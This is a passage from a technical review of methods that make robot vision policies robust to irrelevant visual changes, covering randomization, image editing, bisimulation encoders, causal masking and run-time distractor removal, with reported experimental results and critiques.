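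Even when training is stable, a badly chosen alteration can make an agent less robust. On a similar pushing task, an agent trained without strong alterations had an average return of 7.2 under random colours and 0.9 in front of video backgrounds. SODA with random convolution did worse, at 1.4 and −4.5, although it learned the task equally well in the training scene. SODA with random overlay reached 18.0 and 13.9.

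### Randomized simulators

A simulator can repaint the whole scene before drawing each image, a technique called domain randomization. Sadeghi and Levine used it, with about 200 mostly realistic materials, to train a drone to avoid collisions. Tobin, Fong and colleagues later applied it to a task that needs precision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network only on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image.

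For each simulated image, Tobin and colleagues chose new textures for every surface, new lights and new object positions. They also included up to ten distractors and moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, and were not meant to look realistic. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes varied enough, the network would treat the real world as one more variation.

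The researchers tested the network on 480 photographs of eight simple shapes. Averaged over the shapes, the error was 1.0 cm for an object alone on the table, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid it. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulated and real images remained. Also, unlike a policy's errors, a detector's errors do not change the next image it receives, although the researchers later used their detectors to guide a robot's grasps in clutter.

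More recent work applies visual randomization to whole policies and finds that realistic variety works better than plain colours. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors. With grey objects and no visual randomization, success fell to between 5% and 20%. Randomizing solid colours and lighting, much as Tobin and colleagues did, left a gap that photorealistic materials closed. *RoboRender* (2026) criticizes standard randomization for producing incoherent frames and uses a video generator to make realistic ones.

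Studies disagree about which features are most important to vary in training. *VLK* (2026) tested a humanoid's walking in simulation under varied lighting and camera settings. The success rate was 41% without randomization, 48% when training varied only the camera, 87% when it varied only the lighting, and 90% with both. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying backgrounds, lighting and distractors, and that varying everything worked best. An arm may need more accurate geometry than a walking robot because a small position error can make it miss its target. Table height is also not a distractor, since a higher table requires a different movement. Rankings from one kind of robot are therefore a poor guide to another.

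### Viewpoints tied to tasks

Varied data can still contain a shortcut if the variation is correlated with the task. Xing and colleagues tested this with ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. Each task had a different starting position for the bowl and an instruction to match. In training, one group of tasks appeared only from one range of camera angles, and the other group only from a different range. The experimenters then swapped the ranges for the test.

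The researchers measured the success rate after the swap and also had people score videos of each trial. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly showed the behaviour paired with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The score distinguishes shortcut learning from poor execution, either of which can lower the success rate.

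The policies were Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions, and two VLAs, MiniVLA and π0. In all three, widening each range of angles or moving the two ranges closer together reduced use of the shortcut and raised success, in some cases from zero. Shortcut use usually fell before success began to rise, so a developer who looked only at success rates could miss early progress. More bowl positions per group also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suspect that Diffusion Policy could not identify the features that defined the task because it received no instructions.

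These experiments are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. Xing and colleagues chose ranges of angles around the point where each policy switched from following the shortcut to following the task, so the effects could be much smaller with a typical dataset.

Another test increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success after the swap fell to zero. Counting viewpoints would make the second dataset seem five times as diverse, but its viewpoints reveal more about the task. With two viewpoints and five tasks in each, the viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task and leaves five possibilities. With ten, it provides 3.3 bits and identifies the task completely.

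Xing and colleagues also tried two remedies on the physical arm that had followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. Its policy, π0, had learned from 20 demonstrations of moving a bag of tissues, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were always on the table. One remedy added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. The other used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the opposite side.

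| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object seen from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With ten trials for each swapped pairing, these rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. Both remedies probably helped, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and no comparison run added the same number of demonstrations from one side only.

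With the third object added, the shortcut score fell to zero even though the tissue bag and the snack bag still each appeared from only one side. If the third object made up half of the demonstrations from each camera, the viewpoint still carried half a bit of information about the task. Developers may therefore not need to film every object from every angle. A few objects that appear under all conditions might be enough, though one trial with three objects cannot establish how many a large dataset would need.

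### Edited demonstrations

Developers with a large dataset can edit its images instead of recording new demonstrations. Since 2023, systems such as GenAug and ROSIE have used image generators to change the scenes in demonstrations while keeping the recorded movements.

Physical trials show that training on edited recordings can help a robot handle appearances missing from the original recordings. *ReShoot* (2026) recorded four tasks with black objects and generated versions with red, blue, green and white ones. On real objects in the new colours, a policy trained only on the recordings failed all 40 trials, while one also trained on the generated versions succeeded in 47.5%. Results also depend on the quality of the editing method. Across 170 unfamiliar backgrounds on one task, *RoboAug* (2026) reports an average success rate of 54.0% for its own method and 36.8% for GenAug, whose success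 rate fell more as the backgrounds became more intricate.

Editing each frame separately with a generator can introduce faults that never occur in a real room, such as a wall pattern that flickers over time or differs between cameras. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the new scenery once and then rendering it from each camera's recorded position. It uses the joint readings to find the robot's pixels and a segmentation network to outline the task objects, then pastes both over the new scenery.

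π0.5 was fine-tuned on 1,793 demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in percent over 150 physical trials. RoboEngine is an earlier generative method that edits frame by frame. The "noise" policy was trained on copies of the demonstrations in which everything except the robot and the task objects was crudely distorted.

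| Training data | Training steps | Normal scene | Added objects | Steel table surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30,000 | 66.7 | 18.0 | 50.7 |
| Half real, half Augmentron | 30,000 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Real plus Augmentron | 45,000 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| Real plus RoboEngine | 45,000 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| Real plus noise | 45,000 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

The policies in the top two rows are the most directly comparable because they were trained on the same amount of data with the same schedule. Replacing half of the real demonstrations with edited ones improved success in all three conditions. But only one policy was trained for each combination of task and training data, so the trials cannot show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

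In the condition with added objects, crude noise did about as well as RoboEngine's generated scenes, and in the other two conditions it did somewhat better. This fits the principle that the background must vary independently of the action, whether or not it looks real. Augmentron did better than both, but its policy was also trained on more edited data.

Poor editing may have hurt performance on the flower task. In the normal scene, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in 46% of trials, compared with 20% for the RoboEngine policy and 26% for the noise policy, even though those two trained for longer. Edits that blur or cut off a thin stem would do more harm here than when the robot folds a towel, but Tandon and colleagues do not test this explanation.

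Editing can also take a lot of computing. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, RoboEngine took 8.1 hours to edit half an hour of recordings from four cameras, and Augmentron took 0.47 hours. At those rates, the full 9.2 hours of demonstrations would take RoboEngine about six days and Augmentron less than nine hours. Adding the noise probably takes far less computing than either, so it is a useful baseline for anyone considering a generative method.

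As with Fei and colleagues' replays in altered scenes, the recorded movement must still suit the edited image, so developers cannot use this kind of editing to add an obstacle in the arm's path or move the target. The robot and the objects also keep their original shading, so pasting them into a new room does not train the policy on how they would look under different lighting.

Xing and colleagues tested object swapping with demonstrations that showed a banana only on a yellow tablecloth, recorded from the left, and a watermelon only without the cloth, recorded from the right. They then pasted each fruit into the other's scenes. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a similar simulated experiment. The researchers judged these policies mainly by whether the arm reached for the right object, because the pasting was too imprecise to test task success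 fairly. The edited demonstrations also kept the movements recorded for the original fruit, and a grip that works for a banana may not suit a watermelon.

### Comparing actions across pairs of scenes

Augmentation gives the policy more varied images but does not directly compare its actions on them. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add that comparison to reinforcement learning. They fine-tune a VLA in a simulator with PPO, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. For each image o, they make two others. In o_same, the distractors are gone and the background is different, so the action should stay the same. In o_moved, the target object has a new position or orientation, so the action should usually change. Training then minimizes

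L = L_PPO + α · D(o, o_same) − β · min(c, D(o, o_moved))

where D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between two images and is zero if they are identical. The constants α and β set the strength of the two added terms. The cap c stops the policy from gaining by making its actions ever more different. The reward for completing the task does not change.

The test was a pick-and-place task with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, target positions and clutter. Compared with PPO alone, the method raised the average success rate from 46.25% to 62.87% for π0.5 and from 77.90% to 87.00% for OpenVLA. The table shows each term's contribution for π0.5, in percent.

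| Training | Texture | Lighting | Target position | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With the invariance term | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With the sensitivity term | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The invariance term accounts for most of the gain. Used alone, the sensitivity term did not help with new target positions, which it was designed to handle. A possible reason is that its formula encourages any change in the policy's action when the target moves, including a movement in the wrong direction, and only the task reward favours the correct movement.

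The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from comparing actions. Plain PPO was not trained on the altered images, and Peng and colleagues do not report a version that trained on them without comparing actions. Both methods used the same 16 table textures, though, so the altered images added little new scenery.

Fine-tuning took about three days on eight H100 processors for π0.5 and about one day for OpenVLA. The trained policy needs no extra computation in use. The greater obstacle for physical robots is that the method relies on the simulator to identify each object's pixels and redraw the scene with the target moved. Peng and colleagues suggest that a segmentation network could identify the pixels instead, but they tested the method only in simulation.

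### Lost cues and changes nobody varied

Every remedy of this kind depends on someone's judgement of what is irrelevant. Tobin and colleagues gave all their objects random colours, so their detector could use only shape and size. This suited their task, which involved eight different shapes. But when Watanabe and colleagues trained a robot arm on random colours, it chose between a red and a blue ball at random.

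Experiments on video games by Laskin and colleagues suggest that the best image augmentation depends on the task. After training on 100 levels of BigFish, an agent scored 1.9 on unseen levels without augmentation, 5.4 with random crops, and 1.0 with either random convolution or random colour changes. In StarPilot, random convolution reduced the score from 18.0 to 7.4. But in a version of CoinRun whose test levels had unfamiliar colours and styles, random convolution and colour changes helped more than cropping. In BigFish and StarPilot, these augmentations may have removed a useful cue, or they may only have slowed learning.

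The opposite risk is that a policy in use meets a kind of change that was absent from its training data. For changes in appearance, the results are fairly good. SODA agents trained on images blended with photographs coped well with random colours, which look quite different from the blended images. Peng and colleagues did not vary the lighting in training, yet π0.5's success rate under new lighting rose by 23 points.

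Changes in geometry transfer less well. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 with the camera rotated by up to 20 degrees and made the invariance term compare different camera angles. The policy succeeded in about 70% of trials within that range, but at 24 degrees success fell to 38%, compared with 28% for PPO alone. Fei and colleagues' fine-tuning on altered LIBERO scenes also did little to improve performance from new starting poses, which the added data did not include.

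## Trials of remedies in what the policy encodes

A policy's encoder turns each image into a short list of features, and the rest of the policy uses only those features, so a background that the encoder leaves out cannot affect the policy's actions. Varied training data makes an encoder drop the background only indirectly. Researchers have also tried to remove it directly, by changing what the encoder learns to predict or by filtering its output. All of these methods need a source of information about what is irrelevant, such as a reward, a set of labels or a list of image changes to ignore.

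### Why reconstruction keeps the background

A common way to train an encoder φ is to add a decoder ψ, which redraws the image o from the features. The pair, called an autoencoder, learns to minimize

‖ψ(φ(o)) − o‖²

This error counts every pixel equally. Suppose a ball covers 16 pixels of an image and a changing background covers 3,200. For the same error per pixel, the background contributes 200 times as much error as the ball. If the features cannot hold both, training keeps the background and loses the ball.

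Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, point out that this problem is less evident in popular simulated tasks, where almost any change in the image is likely to matter, but that a car's cameras mostly record clouds, buildings and other things irrelevant to driving. In their tests, SLAC, a reconstruction-based method, generally did best against plain backgrounds but was easily distracted by moving ones.

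### Bisimulation

Zhang and colleagues use the reward to decide what an encoder should keep. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. A feature therefore counts if it affects the reward now or at any later time. Exact equality is rare, so researchers use a distance instead:

d(s₁, s₂) = max_a [ (1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) ]

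Here R is the reward, P(s, a) is the distribution of next states after action a in state s, and c, in the range [0, 1), sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive because W uses d to measure that distance.

For example, suppose a cart stands on its mark and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The wall is red in state A and blue in state B, so most of their pixels differ. The only available action is to wait, which changes nothing. The rewards are equal, so d(A, B) = c · d(A, B), and since c is less than 1, the distance must be zero. State C looks almost identical to A, with a red wall, but the cart is stuck just off its mark and earns nothing. With c = 0.9, d(A, C) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 · d(A, C), which gives a distance of 1.

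To train an encoder this way, Zhang and colleagues take pairs of recorded images and minimize

(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · W(P̂(z₁, a₁), P̂(z₂, a₂)))²

where z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two images, r and a are the rewards and actions recorded with them, γ is the discount factor, and P̂ is a network that predicts the next features. No decoder is involved. With natural videos behind simulated bodies, this did substantially better than training with reconstruction. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy drove 179 metres on average in attempts of up to 50 seconds, compared with 123 metres for the same learning algorithm without a special encoder objective. A related method, DeepMDP, drove only 107 metres but had milder collisions. None of these policies was a good driver.

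The method fails when rewards are sparse. If a robot earns a reward only for finishing its task and has never finished it, every recorded reward is zero. An encoder that gives all images the same features then satisfies the formula, and the policy cannot distinguish between situations.

Even a frequent reward may leave out something important. Zhang and colleagues note that an encoder trained for walking would not represent objects that the robot might later have to pick up. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds more generally that bisimulation is better suited to a known reward than to preparing for unknown tasks. This also matters for safety, because if a robot arm loses no reward for knocking over a glass, its encoder is not trained to represent the glass.

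Backgrounds that move or persist can also leak into the features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, trace this to the transitions the agent learns from, which obey

p(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · q(x′ | x)

where s is the relevant state, x the background, and a prime marks the next step. The agent observes only the left side, so its data include the background's own motion, q. The training formula also removes such a leak slowly. Suppose one feature records the colour of the wall and differs by 1 between two otherwise identical scenes. If the walls stay as they are, the predicted next features also differ by 1, and with γ = 0.99 the formula asks for a difference of 0.99, only 1% smaller.

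Wang and colleagues instead train the encoder to predict the rewards that would follow a fixed list of actions. The background affects neither the actions nor the rewards, so it does not help the prediction. But this method also needs informative rewards.

### World models that do not redraw the image

A world model is a network that predicts the consequences of actions, often so that an agent can plan. Some world models use a decoder to reconstruct the predicted images, while others predict only features. Without a decoder, the model is not trained to store every pixel, but removing the decoder does not by itself train the model to discard the background.

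TD-MPC2 plans with a world model that has no decoder, and it lost nearly all of its score to video backgrounds in the tests by Park and colleagues. It had trained in a single fixed scene, where nothing indicated that the background was irrelevant. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) addresses the same problem, that features learned by prediction typically still contain irrelevant information. It converts these features into a second set whose distances approximate a bisimulation metric, and plans with that set.

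### When pretrained encoders help

Developers can also train the encoder beforehand on other data or with another objective, then freeze it while the policy learns. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) compared several such encoders using a million recorded steps per dataset. The tasks were to make a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid move, and to steer a four-legged robot through mazes. The table shows how behavioural cloning performed with each encoder on the movement tasks.

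| Encoder training | What the encoder learns to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None beforehand | The demonstrator's action, together with the policy | Best or tied |
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two successive images | About equal to no pretraining |
| Autoencoder | The image itself | Worse |
| Latent forward dynamics | The features of the next image | Poor |
| DINO, a general image network | Nothing from these datasets | Worse |

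In the mazes, plain behavioural cloning did best and pretraining only did harm.

Ortiz and colleagues tested what the encoders had kept by training decoders to recover the image and the simulated body's true state from the frozen features. With distractors present, features from plain cloning and inverse dynamics yielded the worst images but the most accurate states. Those images lacked the background objects and the body's altered colour. The autoencoder's features yielded the best images but less accurate states, and its policies were worse. Latent forward dynamics yielded the least accurate states, which is further evidence that avoiding reconstruction is not enough.

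Shah and Kumar (2021), in *RRL*, had judged pretraining more favourably. They froze a network trained to label photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, and used it as the encoder for a policy controlling a simulated hand. The policy learned first from 25 human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. They report that it withstood visual distractors better than FERM, a method that learns its features from images of the task. They argue that the pretrained features remain useful when the scene changes because ImageNet covers a far wider range of scenes than any one task.

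The two studies disagree, possibly because they compared pretraining with different alternatives. The cloned policies in DMC-VB learned from large datasets with varied backgrounds and were tested on new backgrounds of the same kind. Those policies could learn from the demonstrations alone that the background did not predict the action. An encoder trained on one task in unchanging surroundings cannot learn this from its training data, so pretrained features can help it more.

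Another result in *DMC-VB* fits this explanation. When only 20 expert demonstrations were available, pretraining on a large set of poorer ones improved the policy, especially with distractors. But the studies also differ in their tasks, learning algorithms and images, and Ortiz and colleagues leave the cause open. Testing the explanation would require varying the number of training backgrounds while keeping the tasks and encoders the same.

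A pretrained encoder's original training determines which visual details count as relevant. ImageNet's labels name objects, so features learned from them should distinguish a mug from a bowl but need not record how full the mug is. Pretraining does not guarantee robustness to lighting either. In trials by Sharma and colleagues, one pretrained network failed under an extra lamp.

### Searching for the causes of an action

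De Haan and colleagues propose to find out by experiment which features cause the demonstrator's actions. They represent each candidate list of causes as a mask G, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. A single network then learns to imitate the demonstrator under randomly chosen masks:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of features, and ⊙ sets a feature to zero when its mask entry is zero. The network also receives the mask, which indicates which features are missing. The trained network contains a policy for every mask, for example one that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes in response to the dashboard light.

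One way to choose among the masks is to run their policies and compare the rewards. The method picks a mask, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight w for each feature by linear regression and picks later masks G with probability proportional to exp(w · G). If runs that use the dashboard light score much lower than runs that do not, the light gets a large negative weight and soon disappears from the masks. The regression needs only n weights to cover the 2ⁿ possible masks of n features, but it assumes that each feature helps or harms independently of the others.

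In MountainCar and Hopper, this found the correct causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. The other way to choose is to ask the expert about the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most. That also identified the causes in both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the policy has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of answers for similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

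The Atari experiments also needed separate features for separate things on the screen, which De Haan and colleagues got from an autoencoder with 30 or 50 features. This worked for simple game screens, but in a cluttered kitchen an autoencoder would again mainly encode whatever covers the most pixels. Trial runs are also hazardous outside a simulator, since testing the dashboard-light policy would mean putting a car that never brakes on the road.

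Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, apply the same search without an autoencoder. Their method, Causal-ACT, masks the 153,600 features that a standard image network produces. In the task, one simulated arm had to pass a red cube to another. Six other cubes lay in the same places throughout training and were absent during the test. The table gives the share of trials in which the arms completed the transfer.

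| Policy | With the six cubes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, the original imitation method | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | – | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT with no features masked | – | 0.02 |
| ACT with 1 to 6 randomly placed cubes in training | – | 0.91 |

A random mask alone doubled ACT's success, so part of the gain probably comes from training with missing features rather than from finding causes. The network may have failed with no features masked because it almost certainly never saw all 153,600 at once during training, which switched each feature off half the time.

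Randomizing the cubes worked slightly better than the search when the number of cubes was drawn uniformly from one to six, but three versions that favoured larger numbers scored only 0.34 to 0.61. Causal-ACT doesn't require choosing a distribution or collecting extra demonstrations, but it needs trial runs with a reward.

Chen and colleagues argue that the features need not correspond to separate objects. They prove that the causes of an action determine it through a unique function, even if the features influence one another, but not that the search will find those causes. If one feature responds to both the red cube and a distractor, a mask cannot keep one response and drop the other. The trials must also include scenes in which the spurious feature misleads the policy, because a policy that relies on the six cubes loses no reward while they stay in place.

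### An information bottleneck against image noise

Several methods from 2026 modify vision-language-action models. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, replace the small network that passes image features to the language model. They start from the information bottleneck principle, which asks for features Z that minimize

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; S)

where X is the output of the image encoder, S is the information the task needs, and I is mutual information. The first term penalizes passing anything on, and the second rewards passing on what is relevant. Nobody can supply S directly, so Fu and colleagues build an assumption into the network instead: relevant channels vary together across the image, while noise varies by itself. A channel is one of the numbers that the encoder computes for every patch of the image.

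The new component measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together, passes the result through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1, and uses the gates to weight the channels. An ordinary path runs alongside it to preserve fine detail. A sigmoid gives 0.5 for an input of zero, so Fu and colleagues' statement that unrelated channels get gates near zero does not fully explain how the component suppresses noise.

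StableVLA, a modified version of VLA-Adapter, was tested on LIBERO with up to 19 kinds of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion that were not in the training data. Tests on a physical robot used digital noise and blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover over it. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks and over four physical tasks.

| Model | LIBERO, clean | LIBERO, strongest corruption | Robot, clean | Robot, corrupted |
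|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2 | 40.3 | 57.5 | 21.5 |
| StableVLA | 96.7 | 67.4 | 60.0 | 44.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6 | 58.9 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 62.7 | 82.5 | 48.1 |

StableVLA improves greatly on VLA-Adapter without extra data. On the physical robot, its success rate also fell by far fewer points than π0.5's when images were corrupted. But π0.5 started so much higher that it still succeeded slightly more often on corrupted images. Each physical-robot result for a given task and corruption setting comes from only ten trials.

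These tests used degraded images and did not include distractors. A white wall or an extra cup forms a coherent pattern across many patches, which the filter treats as signal rather than noise. It could therefore fail to remove a spurious feature such as the white background in the *CUPID* example.

### Attention directed at labelled objects

In *GuidedVLA* (2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues explicitly specify what the policy should attend to. The part of π0 that produces movements contains attention heads, each of which assigns weights to image patches and instruction words and combines information from them according to those weights. Jia and colleagues add heads with assigned roles. An object head is trained to minimise −log m, where m is the share of its attention on the object to be grasped or the place to put it. This penalty is 2.5 when m is 0.08 and 0.17 when m is 0.84. A skill head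 is trained to recognise the current stage of the task, such as sweeping or dumping, and a depth head uses only the output of a network that estimates distances.

The table compares success rates in percent. Each figure for the physical robots comes from 120 trials over six tasks.

| Condition | π0 | GuidedVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 68.2 | 75.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus, moved camera | 62.3 | 73.7 |
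| LIBERO-Plus, new background | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instruction | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Physical robots, familiar conditions | 55.8 | 75.8 |
| Physical robots, distracting objects | 44.2 | 67.5 |
| Physical robots, changed lighting | 57.5 | 79.2 |

On the physical robots, most of GuidedVLA's gain over π0 came from better general skill. It led by 20.0 points in familiar conditions and 23.3 with distracting objects. Those objects lowered π0's success by 11.6 points and GuidedVLA's by 8.3, a modest difference in robustness. Changed lighting did not reduce either policy's success, so that test shows little about sensitivity to light.

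Where the object head attends does seem to matter. When Jia and colleagues increased the share of its attention on the relevant objects from 25% to 100%, success under new object layouts rose from 61.3% to 74.6%. But the background can still influence the policy when this head attends to the right patch, because the model's earlier layers have already mixed information between patches and many of the other heads can attend to anything.

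People chose the three kinds of information in advance. Two AI models then marked the objects in the demonstrations, one of them also labelled the stages, and people checked the results. Labelling 50 demonstrations took about 4 minutes, versus about 43.5 by hand, and 92% needed no correction. A mistake in the list of relevant objects would be harder to notice than a badly drawn outline. For example, training a policy to attend to the carrot and the plate does not encourage it to attend to a hand reaching between them.

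### Predicting a future without the scenery

Kim and colleagues' method, DILL, trains two encoders on altered copies of robot videos. The task encoder learns to give similar features to the same clip under different alterations, while the domain encoder learns to give similar features to different clips under the same alteration. Another loss term discourages the two sets of features from sharing information. The policy then learns to predict the task features of the next few frames, and training tries to remove the domain features from its description of the current image. It chooses its movements from the prediction and this description.

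Kim and colleagues ran their simulated test with swapped camera views on four versions of the policy to find out which part of the remedy prevents shortcuts.

| What the policy learned to predict | Success | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Actions and ordinary future features | 0 | 0.65 |
| Actions and future task features | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| The same, with domain features removed from the current image | 0.58 | 0.05 |

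Predicting the future therefore helped only when the predicted features excluded the scenery. The altered videos alone were not enough either. A policy trained on them with ordinary imitation averaged 38.2% under four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.1% for DILL, although the two did equally well on unchanged tasks. These scores cannot be compared with GuidedVLA's because Kim and colleagues used only the outside camera.

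On the physical robot with swapped viewpoints, DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials and never took the shortcut. A version that used task features from current frames instead of future ones did about as well, at 83.3%. Predicting future features helped a little more when the scene changed, raising success from 77.2% to 82.0% under kinds of change that were not in the encoders' training data.

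DILL treats the camera's position as irrelevant, although a policy needs it to convert an image into a movement. An encoder can meet both requirements by using the position to work out something that is the same from every view, such as a carrot's location relative to the robot, and then discarding the position. With a moved camera, DILL succeeded in 68.4% of the tasks, compared with 39.3% for ordinary imitation on the same altered videos.

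DILL does not always perform best. With new backgrounds, it succeeded in 70.0% of tasks, compared with 93.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Kim and colleagues also defined irrelevance through the alterations they chose, which cover viewpoint, scenery, camera settings and image quality. These do not include a particular demonstrator's habits or typical starting positions, so a policy could still learn shortcuts from them. Kim and colleagues add that a background pattern may be irrelevant in one setting but part of the task in another, in which case removing it everywhere would do harm.

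## Trials of remedies that act while the robot runs

Remedies applied during training require deciding in advance what is irrelevant. Other remedies leave the trained policy unchanged and act while the robot runs, when it already has its instruction and can see the scene. They edit the image, move objects out of the way, correct the policy's output, or monitor for problems and stop the robot.

### Painting out distractors

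Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced BYOVLA, which edits the camera image before a VLA receives it. A vision-language model first lists everything in the scene that the task does not involve, and a segmentation network finds the pixels of each item. BYOVLA then measures how strongly each item affects the policy. It blurs an object, or adds noise to a stretch of background, and computes

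Δ(r) = average of ‖a − a_r‖

where a is a movement the policy chooses for the original image and a_r is one it chooses after region r has changed. Finally, BYOVLA edits only the regions where Δ exceeds a threshold, which is 2 mm for objects and 1 mm for backgrounds. It paints objects out and gives backgrounds a neutral colour.

Octo, a small VLA, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials on a clear table. Adding five objects cut its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA restored it by editing only the irrelevant regions that its sensitivity test identified, but painting out every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues suspect that Octo's training scenes contained clutter, which would make a cleared image unfamiliar. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 100% to 60% with the added objects, and editing everything worked about as well as editing selectively. Most of these comparisons rest on 15 trials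 per condition, too few to establish whether the sensitivity test justifies the extra computation. The editing took about two seconds, whereas Octo alone chooses 13 actions a second. Repeating the test at every step brought no benefit, but nothing in these scenes moved except the robot and what it carried.

A more recent method, CGVD, uses the instruction to decide which objects are relevant (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*). Given "put spoon on towel", it protects the spoon, the towel and the robot, and paints out anything on a list of likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas.

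The segmentation network may mistake a spatula for the spoon, so CGVD scores each candidate as

(1 + c_target − c_distractor) × c_target

where c_target is the network's confidence that the object is the target and c_distractor its confidence that the object is something on the list. A spatula with 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon with 0.8 and 0.3 would score 1.2, and CGVD protects only the highest scorer.

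With 18 objects that resembled the spoon, π0 succeeded in 43.0% of 200 simulated trials without CGVD and in 77.5% with it. Without the check on the target, the editor sometimes painted out the real spoon, and success fell to 65.0%. Filling the gaps with a flat average colour instead of realistic texture reduced success to 56.5%. On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, CGVD consistently did worse than no editing. Its developers suggest that moderate clutter resembles the scenes in the policies' pretraining data, and that the painting can distort the scene's geometry.

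The larger safety problem is that a painted-out object is still on the table. π0 already hit added objects in most of Rasouli and colleagues' cluttered scenes, and a policy lacks the information to avoid an obstacle that has been removed from its images. The results for BYOVLA and CGVD are success rates and do not count collisions. CGVD also paints its clean background only once, then pastes it over the same places in every later image and restores only the robot's pixels. If a person's hand reached into one of those places, it would not appear in the images the policy receives.

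### Clearing the table

A robot can avoid that problem by physically moving the objects. *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model some earlier attempts by the policy, each labelled as a success or a failure. The model works out the success rate for each set of objects on the table and keeps the sets with the highest rate. It then picks the largest of these sets whose objects are all in the new scene, and the robot removes everything else with pre-programmed movements. For example, if the policy always succeeded beside a book and a mug but sometimes failed when a toy was there too, the robot would remove only the toy from a scene containing all three. The robot always removes objects that were absent from the earlier attempts.

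On three physical tasks with one to five distractors, StageCraft raised the average success rate of π0.5 and SmolVLA by 40 percentage points after ten example attempts. It added about 200 seconds to each run. In simulation, it removed an average of 1.14 objects for a policy trained on 250 demonstrations and 3.09 for a weaker one trained on 50, whose success rate rose from zero to 66%.

The vision-language model needs the detailed procedure. When Pangaonkar and colleagues asked it only to remove as few distractors as possible, in 12 of 25 simulated attempts it removed a cup that the task required. Even with the full procedure, it classed the robot's grey disposal bin as relevant to the physical tasks, presumably because the bin was present in every example. This did no harm, but the same kind of inference from co-occurrence misleads the policies.

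BYOVLA, CGVD and StageCraft all define relevance by the task, but a hazard may be unrelated to it. For example, an instruction about a spoon and a towel would not mention a lit candle between them.

### Comparing actions with and without the target

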